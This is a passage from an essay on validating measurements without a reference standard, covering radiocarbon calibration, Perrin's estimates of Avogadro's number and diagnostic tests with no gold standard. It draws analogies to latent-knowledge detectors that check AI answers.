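Unlike the thermometer makers, the chemists who developed radiocarbon dating in Chicago in the 1940s could test their method against an independent reference, meaning a source of correct values that does not depend on the instrument being tested. Museums and tree-ring laboratories could give them wood whose age historians or ring counts had already established. Radiocarbon dating passed this test, although one of its two basic assumptions was false.

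### How carbon-14 gives an age

Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, break up atoms high in the atmosphere and release neutrons. A neutron that strikes a nitrogen atom can turn it into carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon. The carbon-14 combines with oxygen to form carbon dioxide, which plants absorb. Animals eat the plants, so living things contain about the same proportion of carbon-14 as the air. After death they take in no more, and half of what remains decays back into nitrogen every 5,730 years.

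If a sample contained an amount N₀ of carbon-14 at death and contains N now, then

N = N₀ e^(−t/τ), so t = τ ln(N₀/N),

where t is the time since death and τ is the average lifetime of a carbon-14 atom, about 8,300 years. Willard Libby, who won the Nobel Prize for the method, gives a handy rule in *Radiocarbon Dating, Memories and Hopes*: an error of 1% in the measured amount changes the age by 83 years.

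For example, Jull, Pearson and colleagues (2018), in *Radiocarbon Dating and Intercomparison of Some Early Historical Radiocarbon Samples*, measured a ring that a giant sequoia in California grew in 928 BC. It had 0.7026 times as much carbon-14 as the modern standard. Laboratories still use an early estimate of the half-life, 5,568 years, to keep old and new results comparable, and this makes τ 8,033 years. The age is therefore

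t = 8,033 × ln(1/0.7026) = 2,835 years,

counted back from 1950. The ring was really 2,877 years old by then, so the result is 42 years too low.

The sample alone does not determine N₀, because an old sample from an atmosphere rich in carbon-14 can contain as much of it as a younger sample from a poorer atmosphere. Libby assumed that N₀ had always had its present value, because he reasoned that cosmic rays had produced carbon-14 at a steady rate for tens of thousands of years, long enough for production and decay to balance. If the air once held (1 + d) times as much carbon-14 as it does now, the formula underestimates the age of a sample from that time by τ ln(1 + d).

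Libby's student Ernest Anderson tested a related assumption, that the carbon-14 level is the same worldwide. He measured wood from places as far apart as the Yukon and Tierra del Fuego, and seal oil from Antarctica, and found about the same level everywhere. This was good evidence that winds and oceans mix carbon-14 thoroughly, but nearly all his samples were modern, so it was no evidence that the level had stayed the same over time.

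### The 1949 test

Arnold and Libby (1949), in *Age Determinations by Radiocarbon Content*, compared radiocarbon ages with known ages for wood from seven objects, two of which they combined into one result. For each measurement they burned about an ounce of wood, extracted the carbon and spread eight grams of it around the inside of a radiation counter. The ages are in years before 1949:

| Wood | Known age | Radiocarbon age |
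|---|---|---|
| Douglas fir from a cave in Arizona, dated by its rings | 1,372 ± 50 | 1,100 ± 150 |
| Egyptian coffin of the Ptolemaic period | 2,149 ± 150 | 2,300 ± 450 |
| Floor of a palace in Syria | 2,624 ± 50 | 2,600 ± 150 |
| Giant sequoia, dated by its rings | 2,928 ± 52 | 3,005 ± 165 |
| Funeral boat of the pharaoh Sesostris III | 3,792 ± 50 | 3,700 ± 400 |
| Tombs of the pharaohs Djoser and Sneferu | 4,600 ± 75 | 4,750 ± 250 |

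Only the Douglas fir result was off by more than one standard deviation, and chance alone should produce about two such errors in six. Arnold and Libby also measured anthracite coal, which is so old that its carbon-14 has decayed, and found no significant radioactivity. This made laboratory contamination an unlikely source of error.

They concluded that their two assumptions, constant cosmic rays and unaltered samples, were "probably justified" for wood up to 4,600 years old. They also took the good fit of the oldest samples to show that cosmic rays had been constant to within about 10% for up to 20,000 years, because the carbon-14 in the air at any moment is what remains from many thousands of years of production.

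No generally accepted dates existed for objects more than 5,000 years old, so Arnold and Libby and their advisers planned to check whether radiocarbon dates in that range were consistent with each other. They would use many kinds of samples from eleven archaeological and geological problems, and hoped to have a decisive test within a year. This could have exposed contaminated samples or careless laboratory work, but it was poorly suited to detecting a change in the atmosphere. Because the air is well mixed, such a change shifts the ages of all samples from the same century by nearly the same amount, so charcoal from Peru and peat from Scandinavia could both give nearly the same wrong date.

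### How tree rings exposed the drift

Trees in the same region grow wide rings in good years and narrow ones in bad years. Researchers can match these patterns between living trees and older timber to build a sequence much longer than the life of any one tree and give each ring a calendar year. They may miss a ring or join two pieces of timber in the wrong place, but these mistakes do not depend on radioactivity.

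*Evolution of Radiocarbon Calibration* (Reimer, 2021) traces how scientists used tree rings to check radiocarbon dates. In 1958 Hessel de Vries of the University of Groningen showed that the carbon-14 level had varied by up to 1% over the previous 400 years. Two years later, laboratories in Cambridge, Copenhagen and Heidelberg found a variation of 1.5% in sequoia rings spanning twelve centuries. An error of 1.5% shifts a date by about 125 years, too little for the counters of 1949 to detect. Larger discrepancies appeared in bristlecone pines, which live for thousands of years. By 1970 the chemist Hans Suess had used these pines to extend the corrections back to 5400 BC.

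Radiocarbon dates had also begun to conflict with what The Pennsylvania Gazette calls well-established dates of Egyptian artifacts. The conflict alone did not show whether the chemists or the historians were wrong. The bristlecone rings supported the historians, because correcting the Egyptian radiocarbon dates with the rings removed any significant difference from the historical dates.

The drift was already present in the wood that Arnold and Libby tested. Jull and colleagues obtained pieces of several of the original objects and measured them again, with errors of only 10 to 30 years. Converted to the half-life that Arnold and Libby used, the new readings are about 110 years too low for the boat of Sesostris, 340 for Sneferu's tomb and 380 for Djoser's. The air in the time of Djoser and Sneferu therefore held 4% or 5% more carbon-14 than the modern standard. (For the younger Douglas fir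 the error goes the other way, by about 200 years.)

The first test missed this mainly because its uncertainties were so large. A shortfall of about 350 years is less than one and a half times the uncertainty of 250 years on the oldest result. There was also some bad luck. A list published in 1951 gives the two tombs separately, with radiocarbon ages of 3,979 years for Djoser's wood and 4,802 for Sneferu's. The modern reading for Sneferu is 4,120, so the 1951 figure was nearly 700 years too high, probably because solid carbon was difficult to count. In 1949 Arnold and Libby had averaged the two tombs, and this mistake more than cancelled the drift. The average therefore fitted well, and as the oldest point on their graph it was the basis for their claim about the previous 20,000 years.

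The carbon-14 level varies with the strength of the Earth's magnetic field and the solar wind, which deflect cosmic rays. It also varies with ocean circulation, which affects how much carbon-14 stays in the air. During the last ice age the level was at times up to 70% above the modern one. That excess makes a sample look about 4,400 years too young, and the conventional half-life, which is a little too short, raises the error to about 5,200 years.

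### Building the calibration curve

A calibration curve gives the radiocarbon age that a sample from each calendar year would have. Archaeologists use it in reverse, to find the calendar years that fit a measured radiocarbon age. More than one year may fit, because the carbon-14 level in the atmosphere sometimes fell quickly enough for samples of different ages to end up with the same amount of carbon-14. Between about 800 and 400 BC the curve is so flat that a single measurement can hardly narrow down the date.

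The first calibration curves provoked a dispute over whether their small wiggles were real. Suess drew many wiggles in his and said he had done so with "cosmic schwung" (*Schwung* is German for verve), which did little for confidence in them. Others preferred smooth curves, partly because these gave only one calendar date for each measurement. In 1975 the statistician Malcolm Clark found that repeated measurements of the same rings differed by more than the laboratories' stated errors, and judged that the data did not justify the wiggles. By the end of the decade, Suess had found matching wiggles in German oak and Californian pine, and the Groningen laboratory had confirmed them in the oak with more precise counters. This agreement between different trees and laboratories settled the question, which finer analysis of the old data could not do.

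Researchers also had to correct the tree-ring sequences. Reimer reports that a comparison of two German oak sequences in the 1990s showed that one was missing 41 years. A weak join elsewhere in the German oak sequence had put its older trees 54 years out of place. The Seattle laboratory found that radon had contaminated some of its samples, corrected for it in 1993, and halved the correction five years later. None of this undermined the main finding, since mistakes of a few decades cannot explain discrepancies of several centuries.

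For ages beyond the reach of tree rings, researchers have to use other natural records:

- Lake Suigetsu in Japan has sediment in annual layers, called varves, which contain leaves and twigs. The plants took their carbon directly from the air, but some layers are hard to count.
- Stalagmites can be dated by the decay of uranium into thorium. Some of their carbon comes from old limestone, which contains no carbon-14, so they look too old.
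- Corals also allow uranium–thorium dating, while the shells of tiny sea creatures take their dates from the sediment around them. Both get their carbon from seawater, which has less carbon-14 than the air.

Researchers measure the error from limestone or seawater in the part of a record that overlaps with tree rings, and use it to correct the older part. This is bootstrapped calibration, in which each stage relies on the imperfect one before it. The overlap gives an offset of about 480 years for stalagmites from Hulu Cave in China, with a scatter of about 50 years. Two stalagmites from the Bahamas have offsets of roughly 1,500 and 2,200 years, with scatters of 200 to 300 years.

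Researchers also have to assume how the offset behaved before the overlap, which brings back a version of Libby's assumption. The curves up to 2013 treated each ocean record's offset as constant, but comparison with tree rings suggested that the offset in the Cariaco Basin, off Venezuela, dropped abruptly during a cold period about 12,000 years ago. The current curve uses a model of ocean circulation to let the ocean offsets vary. For Hulu Cave, researchers still assume that the offset fluctuates around a fixed average. This assumption has some geological support, because the water that formed the stalagmites passed through rock in which iron oxides had largely replaced the limestone.

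The current curve for the Northern Hemisphere is IntCal20, described by Reimer, Austin and colleagues, in *The Intcal20 Northern Hemisphere radiocarbon age calibration curve (0-55 cal kBP)*. Its parts rest on different evidence:

| Years before 1950 | Main records | Source of the calendar ages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 12,300 | Tree rings | Ring sequences that reach the present |
| 12,300 to 13,900 | Tree rings | Separate sequences, placed by matching their carbon-14 patterns |
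| 13,900 to 54,000 | Stalagmites, lake and ocean sediments, some tree rings, and corals up to 25,000 years old | Uranium–thorium dating, layer counts and matching between records |
| 54,000 to 55,000 | Ocean sediment from the Cariaco Basin | Matching to climate changes at Hulu Cave |

The older part of the calibration curve is much less certain. For ages between 34,000 and 42,000 years, switching from the 2013 curve to the 2020 one can make a date up to 700 years older. Between 42,000 and 50,000 years, it can make a date more than 1,000 years younger, which affects estimates of how long Neanderthals and modern humans overlapped in Europe. Older samples are also harder to measure, because only about 0.25% of the original carbon-14 remains after 50,000 years, so a trace of modern carbon can spoil the result.

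The records in this part are also less independent than one would expect from their number. The group that produces the curve tries not to rely too heavily on any one location, according to the Fukui Prefectural Varve Museum's *Research Results*. But its members date several ocean sediments by matching climate changes in them to those at Hulu Cave, they used the Hulu carbon-14 record to drive the ocean model, and they adjusted the Suigetsu layer count to fit Hulu. A mistake in the Hulu record could therefore affect the others too. The best protection is evidence obtained in some other way, such as the independently determined age of a huge volcanic eruption in Italy about 40,000 years ago, which agrees well with the curve.

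In 2004 the group did not recommend a curve beyond 26,000 years, because the older records disagreed too much. It plotted a possible curve, which it called NotCal04 to make clear that nobody should use it for calibration. Archaeologists used it anyway, including for dates from the painted cave at Chauvet in France.

### Extrapolating from a successful test

Wedgwood's pyrometer, which failed, had hardly any evidence behind it, but radiocarbon dating had sound physics and a good record on objects of known age. Within the range that could be checked, its error was never large enough to distinguish clearly from noise in the 1949 measurements, but outside that range the error grew more than tenfold. A latent-knowledge detector that does well on questions people can check could fail in the same way on questions they can't.

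Modern measurements of the same tombs show the drift clearly, so with more precise equipment Arnold and Libby could in principle have found it without any older samples. This is a reason to check how a detector's errors change as questions get harder, as some experiments on easy-to-hard generalisation do, and not only its average score. But a trend near the edge of the checkable range does not show how large the error will become beyond it, just as nobody could have predicted an excess of 70% in the ice age from one of 5% in ancient Egypt.

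To measure the error in older samples, researchers needed a second dating method, such as counting tree rings, whose errors had different causes. Adding more radiocarbon laboratories would not have been enough, since they would all have made the same assumption about the atmosphere. Probes trained on the same human labels have a similar weakness. A formal proof that the pump software is correct would be a more independent check, as tree rings were, because its validity does not depend on what the labellers believed. However, tree rings provided a continuous check over nearly 14,000 years, while proofs are available for only some questions, and those may be the ones on which a detector is least likely to fail.

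## Avogadro's number: agreement between independent methods

In 1900, physicists could not directly check their estimates of the size of atoms, because nobody could count the molecules in a sample of known weight. They had several indirect methods, each with its own assumptions.

They needed Avogadro's number, N, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance called a gram-molecule, such as 32 grams of oxygen. Chemists already knew that an oxygen molecule weighs 16 times as much as a hydrogen molecule. But as the French physicist Jean Perrin explained in his Nobel lecture, *Discontinuous Structure of Matter* (1926), such ratios would be the same if every atom were a thousand times smaller. With N, they could find the actual weight of one oxygen molecule by dividing 32 grams by N. The modern value is about 6.022 × 10²³, which the international system of units has fixed by definition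 since 2019.

The kinetic theory of gases, which treats a gas as moving molecules, had given values for Avogadro's number between 4 × 10²³ and 12 × 10²³. More careful measurements could not narrow this range much, because the theory relied on simplifications such as treating molecules as spheres. Perrin avoided this problem by working with particles large enough to see.

### Counting grains at different heights

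A gas gets thinner with height, and it thins faster if its molecules are heavier. In oxygen at 0 °C, the density halves every 5 kilometres. Perrin supposed that tiny solid grains suspended in water would behave like the molecules of a very heavy gas. If the concentration of grains halved over a height a billion times smaller than in oxygen, the weight of each grain, after allowing for buoyancy, would be a billion times that of an oxygen molecule. Perrin could work out the weight of a grain, and from that the weight of a molecule.

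If n₀ grains are visible at one level and n at a level higher by h, then

n/n₀ = e^(−Nwh/RT), so N = RT ln(n₀/n) / (wh),

where w is the weight of a grain minus its buoyancy, T is the absolute temperature and R is a constant known from ordinary experiments on gases.

The grains were gamboge, a yellow resin. Perrin dissolved it in alcohol, added water to make it separate into tiny spheres, and sorted these by size in a centrifuge. Several months of daily work on a kilogram of resin produced a few tenths of a gram of nearly equal grains. Perrin (1909), in *Mouvement brownien et réalité moléculaire*, describes the most careful count, of 13,000 grains with a radius of 0.212 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). For every 100 grains at the lowest level, there were 47, 22.6 and 12 at levels 30, 60 and 90 micrometres higher. The weight w was about 8.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ newtons, and RT was about 2,437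 joules, so the top and bottom levels give

N = 2,437 × ln(100/12) / (8.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ × 9 × 10⁻⁵) = 7.1 × 10²³.

Perrin's own figure for N was 7.05 × 10²³. Other series of measurements used grains up to 40 times heavier than the lightest, and a different resin, mastic. The roughest series only placed N between 5 and 8 × 10²³, and the rest gave 6.5 to 7.5 × 10²³. Regnault required this kind of comparability of thermometers.

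Perrin also pointed out that the result could easily have been very different. Before the experiment, nobody could have ruled out that the grains would stay evenly spread over such a small height, which would have given a value of zero for N, or that they would all sink to the bottom, which would have given an infinite value.

### Tracking Brownian motion

Small grains in water never stop jittering. The naturalist Robert Brown described this motion in 1827, and later scientists explained it by the impacts of molecules, which do not quite balance on so small a grain. In 1905 Albert Einstein calculated how far a grain should wander. Its average squared displacement along one horizontal direction in time t is

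x² = RTt / (3πζaN),

where a is the grain's radius and ζ is the viscosity of the liquid. If N is larger, each molecule is smaller, the impacts balance better and the grain wanders less.

Perrin's student Chaudesaigues marked the positions of grains every 30 seconds. In one series, x² was 45, 86.5, 140 and 195 square micrometres after 30, 60, 90 and 120 seconds, which is roughly proportional to time, as the formula requires. The values of N calculated from these figures ranged from 6.2 to 7.1 × 10²³. From about 3,000 displacements of both resins, Perrin obtained 7.15 × 10²³, within 1.5% of the value from the height method.

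In an earlier test, Victor Henri had filmed grains of rubber latex and found displacements almost three times larger than Einstein's formula predicted. French physicists concluded that Einstein had made a mistake, but they still believed in molecules. When Perrin's own grains fitted the formula, he attributed Henri's result to some unknown complication or systematic error. This was reasonable, since Henri had only estimated the size of his grains, but the agreement depended partly on which measurements Perrin trusted.

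Both methods also assumed Stokes' law, which gives the drag on a sphere moving slowly through a liquid. Einstein's formula uses the law, and Perrin applied it in one of his ways of finding the grains' radius, which was to time how fast they settled. At first nobody knew whether the law held for such small, agitated grains.

Suppose the real drag was k times what the law predicts. The radius calculated from settling would then be too small by a factor of √k. The height method divides by the cube of the radius, so its value of N would be too large by a factor of k^(3/2). The displacement method's value would be too large by a factor of k because of the drag and a further √k because of the radius, for the same total of k^(3/2). If the real drag was 20% greater than predicted, both values of N would be 31% too high and would still agree.

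Perrin also measured the radius in other ways, which removed a shared error that comparing the two values of N could not have exposed. Counting some 11,000 grains in a suspension of known concentration gave a radius of 0.212 micrometres, and Stokes' law gave 0.213. With larger grains, he measured the length of rows of touching grains.

### The other methods

Perrin collected results from other branches of physics too. One method used radium, which gives off helium atoms at high speed. Ernest Rutherford and Hans Geiger counted these particles, and James Dewar measured the volume of helium gas they produce. A gram of radium together with its decay products releases about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ helium atoms a day, which fill 0.37 cubic millimetres. A gram-molecule of gas fills 22.4 litres, so it contains about 7.1 × 10²³ atoms.

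The table gives values of N, in units of 10²³, from Perrin's 1909 memoir and the 1926 lecture. The last column compares the 1926 values with the modern constant, 6.022.

| Method | 1909 | 1926 | 1926 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grains at different heights | 7.05 | 6.8 | +13% |
| Brownian displacement | 7.15 | 6.4 | +6% |
| Brownian rotation | 6.5 | 6.5 | +8% |
| Viscosity of gases | about 6 | 4 to 12 | −34% to +99% |
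| Blueness of the sky | 3 to 15 | 6.5 | +8% |
| Charge of one electron | 6 to 9 | 6.1 | +1% |
| Radioactivity | 6.2 to 7.1 | 6.2 to 7.0 | +3% to +16% |
| Radiation from hot bodies | 6 to 8 | 6.4 | +6% |
| Light scattered by a fluid near its critical point | – | 7.5 | +25% |

The sky is blue because air molecules scatter blue light more than red, and the strength of the scattering depends on the number of molecules. The electron method divides the charge carried by a gram-molecule of hydrogen ions by the charge of one electron.

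The agreement made the values look more accurate than they were. In 1909 the height method, the displacement method and two of the radium methods gave results between 7.05 and 7.15, all 17% to 19% too high. The agreement was partly luck. One radium method used a half-life of 2,000 years, and the correct value of about 1,600 would have lowered its result from 7.05 to about 5.6. Perrin's collaborator René Costantin later found that grains move more slowly near container walls, and measurements away from the walls lowered the displacement value to 6.4.

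Most of the errors are also in the same direction. The 1926 lecture lists ten single values, including two from denser suspensions, and nine of them are above the modern constant. If the errors were independent and equally likely to be high or low, nine or more would be high only about 1% of the time. Half of the ten values came from Perrin's own work with suspended grains, so they may share a fault. Experimenters may also have looked less hard for mistakes once their results were close to the expected number. Perrin dismissed the idea that the results had influenced each other, arguing that one of the radium calculations came after his own work was published. Although that calculation came too late to influence Perrin, his work could have influenced it.

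### What the agreement was evidence for

Even with these errors, the methods agreed far better than anyone would expect if N had no definite value. In his 1984 book *Scientific Explanation and the Causal Structure of the World*, the American philosopher Wesley Salmon argued that this agreement would be an astonishing coincidence if matter were not made of molecules. Radium, the blue sky and resin grains in water seem to have little to do with each other, so the best explanation of the agreement is a common cause.

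van Fraassen (2008), in *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*, objects that Perrin did not set out to test whether molecules exist. He took them for granted, and every formula for N assumes them. The same is true of other measurements. For example, a physicist can find the ratio of two masses by hanging them over a pulley and timing their acceleration, but only by assuming Newton's laws. In van Fraassen's words, "evidence can be had only relative to the theories themselves".

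On this view, Perrin's achievement was to tie the theory to measurement. The mathematician Hermann Weyl had said this requires that each quantity in a theory can be determined from observations, and that different ways of determining it give the same result. Van Fraassen adds a condition from the philosopher Clark Glymour, that the observations could have contradicted the theory. Atomic theory had failed these requirements before. In the 1820s the chemist Jean-Baptiste Dumas measured the densities of mercury and sulphur vapour and got atomic weights that conflicted with other estimates, and by 1836 he wanted to banish the word "atom" from chemistry. On van Fraassen's reading, Dumas was complaining about failed measurements and had no philosophical objection to invisible things.

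The methods all assume molecules, as van Fraassen says, but this shared assumption does not explain why they agree. Perrin showed that N can be eliminated. If one law gives N in terms of the infrared radiation from a hot body, and another gives it in terms of how resin grains thin out with height, then setting the two equal gives a law that connects the radiation directly to the grains. Every quantity in this law can be measured, and nobody would have had reason to expect the law without the theory of molecules. Someone who rejects molecules must accept a series of such connections as unexplained facts. This gives Salmon's argument considerable force, though it supports only the claim that matter comes in countable units. It does not support the model of molecules as hard elastic balls that Perrin used in his calculations, which physicists already knew to be wrong.

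The Canadian philosopher Robert Hudson doubts that Perrin's case rested on agreement between methods. In *Seeing Things* (2014), he criticises robustness, the idea that a result becomes more credible when several independent methods produce it. He argues that agreement from an unreliable method adds little, and that scientists who already know a method is reliable have less need of the others. He thinks Perrin used the height method as the standard for judging the rest. Perrin's memoir gives this some support, because it ends its comparison by keeping the height method's value, 7.05, as the most probable instead of taking an average. But the memoir also calls the whole collection of results the proof of molecular reality, and the height method alone could not have ruled out some peculiarity of resin grains. The height method was also a poor standard, since in 1909 the cruder measurements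 of charged dust (6.4) and of the charge carried by radium's particles (6.2) were much closer to the modern value.

### The arithmetic of agreement

Hudson's objection is too strong as a general rule, because moderately reliable methods can add up to strong evidence if their errors are independent. Suppose five detectors each return a verdict on whether the pump software is correct, and each is right 70% of the time whatever the truth is. If the software is correct, the chance that all five return "correct" is 0.7⁵, or 0.168. If it is faulty, the chance is 0.3⁵, or 0.00243. Unanimous agreement is therefore

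(0.7/0.3)⁵ ≈ 69

times more likely if the software is correct. An engineer who started with even odds should now accept odds of 69 to 1.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all five detectors are in effect one method, perhaps because they learned from the same human labels. In that case they always agree with each other, and they are right together 70% of the time. The chance that all five return "correct" becomes

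- 0.9 × 0.168 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.221 if the software is correct
- 0.9 × 0.00243 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0322 if it is faulty.

A small chance of a shared error has cut the strength of the evidence by nine-tenths, to a ratio of about 7 to 1.

Adding more detectors does not solve this, and after a point it makes things worse:

| Detectors that all agree | Odds if surely independent | Odds with a 10% chance that they are one method |
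|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 30 | 7.7 |
| 5 | 69 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 4,784 | 3.2 |

Ten independent detectors that are each right 70% of the time would all agree less than 3% of the time. So when ten such detectors do all agree, they are most likely not independent. If we start with a 10% probability that they are all really the same method, that probability rises to 39% after five agree and to 80% after ten.

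The calculation also assumes that each detector is right 70% of the time. Agreement alone does not establish that figure, although statisticians can sometimes estimate error rates from patterns of agreement if they make further assumptions. If each detector were right only half the time, the ratio would be (0.5/0.5)⁵, or 1, and five matching verdicts would provide no evidence that the verdict was correct.

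Philosophers have proved a more general limit. No measure of how well a set of claims fits together can guarantee that a more coherent set is more probable, even if the sources are independent and equally reliable and the sets were equally probable to begin with. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed this in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), as did Erik Olsson in *Against Coherence* (2005).

A small example shows why. Suppose three independent sources each assert one claim, and each is x times as likely to assert a claim if it is false as if it is true. If a₀, a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the chances, before anyone reports, that none, one, two or three of the claims are false, the probability that all three are true after the reports is

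a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³).

Two sets of three claims, A and B, each have a 10% chance of being entirely true. Set A also has a 10% chance that exactly one claim is false and an 80% chance that all three are false, while set B has a 90% chance that exactly two are false. The claims in set A are usually all true or all false, so most people would call that set more coherent. With unreliable sources, where x is 0.5, set A is more likely to be entirely true after the reports, at 40% against 31%. With very reliable sources, where x is 0.05, set B is more likely to be entirely true, at 98% against 95%. Reliable sources rarely make two mistakes at once, so the main remaining risk is a single false claim, which is possible only in set A. Nobody can tell which set deserves more trust without knowing how reliable the sources are.

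### Agreement on a precise number

A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two detectors that both get it wrong always agree. But there are countless wrong values for N, so two wrong measurements of it seldom match by accident.

Suppose five independent methods each place a quantity in one of 20 bands that are equally likely beforehand. Each method is right 70% of the time, and when it is wrong it is equally likely to choose any of the other 19 bands. The chance that all five land in one particular wrong band is (0.3/19)⁵, or about one in a billion. Allowing for the 19 bands in which the true value might lie instead, the odds that the agreed band is right are

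0.7⁵ / (19 × (0.3/19)⁵) ≈ 9 million to 1,

compared with 69 to 1 for a yes-or-no question. But if there is a 10% chance that the five are in effect one method, the odds fall to 0.221/0.030, or about 7.4 to 1. That is hardly better than the 6.9 to 1 for a yes-or-no answer. Precision almost eliminates coincidence, but it does nothing about an error that moves every method to the same wrong value.

Comparing numerical values can still help expose a shared assumption that affects the methods by different amounts. If a mistake raised one value of N by 10% and another by 40%, the two values would disagree, while two yes-or-no verdicts might both stay the same. An error in Stokes' law could have gone unnoticed because, with radii taken from settling speeds, it would have shifted both of Perrin's main results equally.

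Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, uses this advantage of numbers to defend measurement. He accepts that the methods for N all assume particles, so he does not use their agreement as evidence for particles. But none of the methods assumes the value of N, and they all give nearly the same value. He concludes that they have found a "fixed point", a stable feature of the world that does not depend on anyone's theory, even if scientists later change their minds about what it is.

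Isaac argues that scientists can often rescue an agreement about categories by redrawing the categories, as astronomers did when they decided that Pluto was not a planet. They cannot do this with numbers, because the distance between 6 and 7 is fixed before any measurement. The history after Perrin supports Isaac's argument. Physicists refined Avogadro's number from two or three significant figures to four by 1911 and nine by 2014, while comparing results from different methods. If the early agreement had been an accident, they would have had no reason to expect the values to keep converging as instruments improved.

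However, a fixed point may not be the quantity the experimenters meant to measure, and Isaac concedes that any description of it could be wrong. If several detectors converged on a 92.3% probability that the pump software is correct, that figure could be the model's prediction of what a good engineer would say.

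## Medical tests with no definitive test to compare with

The weight that agreement among several detectors deserves depends on how often each one is right. Medical statisticians can estimate how often each of several tests is right from the pattern of agreement among them, without knowing any patient's true diagnosis. But they have to make assumptions to do this, and the test results may not show whether those assumptions are false.

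A test's sensitivity is the share of ill people for whom it is positive, and its specificity is the share of well people for whom it is negative. Prevalence is the share of people who are ill. Doctors can find all three by counting if they know who is ill, but often they don't. Walter and Irwig report that about a third of medical articles evaluating diagnostic tests used no well-defined gold standard, meaning a test accurate enough to settle the diagnosis. They warn against treating one method, such as a senior clinician's judgement, as free of error, because this distorts the estimated error rates of every method compared with it.

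*Defining the True Sensitivity of Culture for the Diagnosis of Melioidosis* (Limmathurotsakul, Jamsen and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with 1,000 infected and 1,000 uninfected people. The accepted test finds only 600 of the infections but never gives a false alarm. A new test has a sensitivity and specificity of 95%. It correctly identifies 380 of the 400 infected people whom the accepted test misses, but these are counted as false alarms, so its specificity appears to be 69%. If researchers score a latent-knowledge detector against human labels, they will likewise count it as wrong wherever it is right and the labellers are wrong.

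### Two tests in two populations

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, proposed giving two tests to everyone in two populations with different prevalences, without assuming that either test is always correct. In each population, a person can test positive on both tests, only the first, only the second, or neither. The frequencies of these four results add up to 1, so three are independent, and two populations supply six. There are also six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two prevalences.

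Suppose an investigator finds these frequencies:

| | Both positive | Only test 1 | Only test 2 | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population A | 0.3625 | 0.1375 | 0.0625 | 0.4375 |
| Population B | 0.0765 | 0.1035 | 0.0485 | 0.7715 |

Test 1 has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, test 2 has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95, and the prevalence is 0.5 in A and 0.1 in B. The investigator does not know these values. The first entry, for example, is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.05. The first term is the proportion of people who are ill and test positive on both tests, and the second is the proportion who are well and test positive on both.

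To work backwards, the investigator first adds up each test's positives. Test 1 is positive for 0.5 of A and 0.18 of B, and test 2 is positive for 0.425 of A and 0.125 of B. If the tests were unrelated, both would be positive for 0.5 × 0.425 = 0.2125 of A. The actual figure is 0.3625, which is 0.15 higher. In B, unrelated tests would both be positive for 0.18 × 0.125 = 0.0225. The actual figure is 0.0765, which is 0.054 higher.

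Let J be a test's sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, which is how much more often the test is positive for ill people than for well ones. If p and q are the prevalences in A and B, then

- p(1 − p)J₁J₂ = 0.15 (excess agreement in A)
- q(1 − q)J₁J₂ = 0.054 (excess agreement in B)
- (p − q)J₁ = 0.5 − 0.18 = 0.32
- (p − q)J₂ = 0.425 − 0.125 = 0.3.

Multiplying the last two equations gives (p − q)²J₁J₂ = 0.096. Dividing each of the first two by this eliminates J₁ and J₂:

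p(1 − p)/(p − q)² = 1.5625 and q(1 − q)/(p − q)² = 0.5625.

Subtracting one from the other gives (1 − p − q)/(p − q) = 1, so p = 0.5. Then (p − q)² = 0.25/1.5625 = 0.16, so p − q is 0.4 or −0.4.

If it is 0.4, then q = 0.1, J₁ = 0.8 and J₂ = 0.75. Test 1's false-alarm rate is its positive rate in A minus pJ₁, which is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. Its specificity is therefore 0.9, and its sensitivity is 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9. The same steps give the correct values for test 2.

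If p − q is −0.4, we get a mirror solution in which "ill" and "well" have changed places. The prevalence in B is 0.9, test 1 has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.1, and test 2 has a sensitivity of 0.05 and a specificity of 0.2. This solution reproduces all eight frequencies exactly, so no amount of further data of this kind could rule it out. Statisticians call a model identifiable if perfect data would fit only one set of values. Assuming that the standard test is better than chance excludes the mirror solution and makes Hui and Walter's model identifiable. That assumption is safe for a test that doctors already find useful, but less safe for a detector on superhuman questions, because a probe can rank a new set of cases almost perfectly backwards, as one of Jayabahu's did.

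Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. They used results from 555 people in a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 at a sanatorium in Missouri. They estimated that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%, and that the prevalence was 2.7% in the school district group and 72% in the sanatorium group. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, the tests had missed 3.0% and 3.3%. These rates agree well with the estimates, but the patients came from the same 1962 study as the sanatorium data, and the comparison doesn't measure false alarms.

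### When the assumptions fail

The method assumes that each test is equally accurate in both populations. Suppose the illness is milder in population B, so the sensitivities there fall to 0.7 and 0.6. The six equations still have a solution, but it gives sensitivities of 0.92 and 0.82, and a prevalence in B of 5% instead of the true 10%. Comparing two detectors on a set of easy questions and a set of hard ones carries the same risk, because the detectors may well be less accurate on the hard ones.

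It also assumes that the tests' errors are independent given the true state. Among ill people, for example, a miss by one test must not make a miss by the other more likely. Hui and Walter considered this reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test, so their choice of two skin tests as an example is surprising.

With independent errors, the two tests in the worked example would both miss 2% of ill people and both give a false alarm for 0.5% of well people. Suppose the real figures are 6% and 2.5%, while each test on its own is exactly as accurate as before. The share of people with two positive results rises to 0.3925 in A and 0.0985 in B, and the method now gives these estimates:

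| | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Test 1 sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Test 1 specificity | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Test 2 sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Test 2 specificity | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Prevalence in A | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Prevalence in B | 0.10 | 0.12 |

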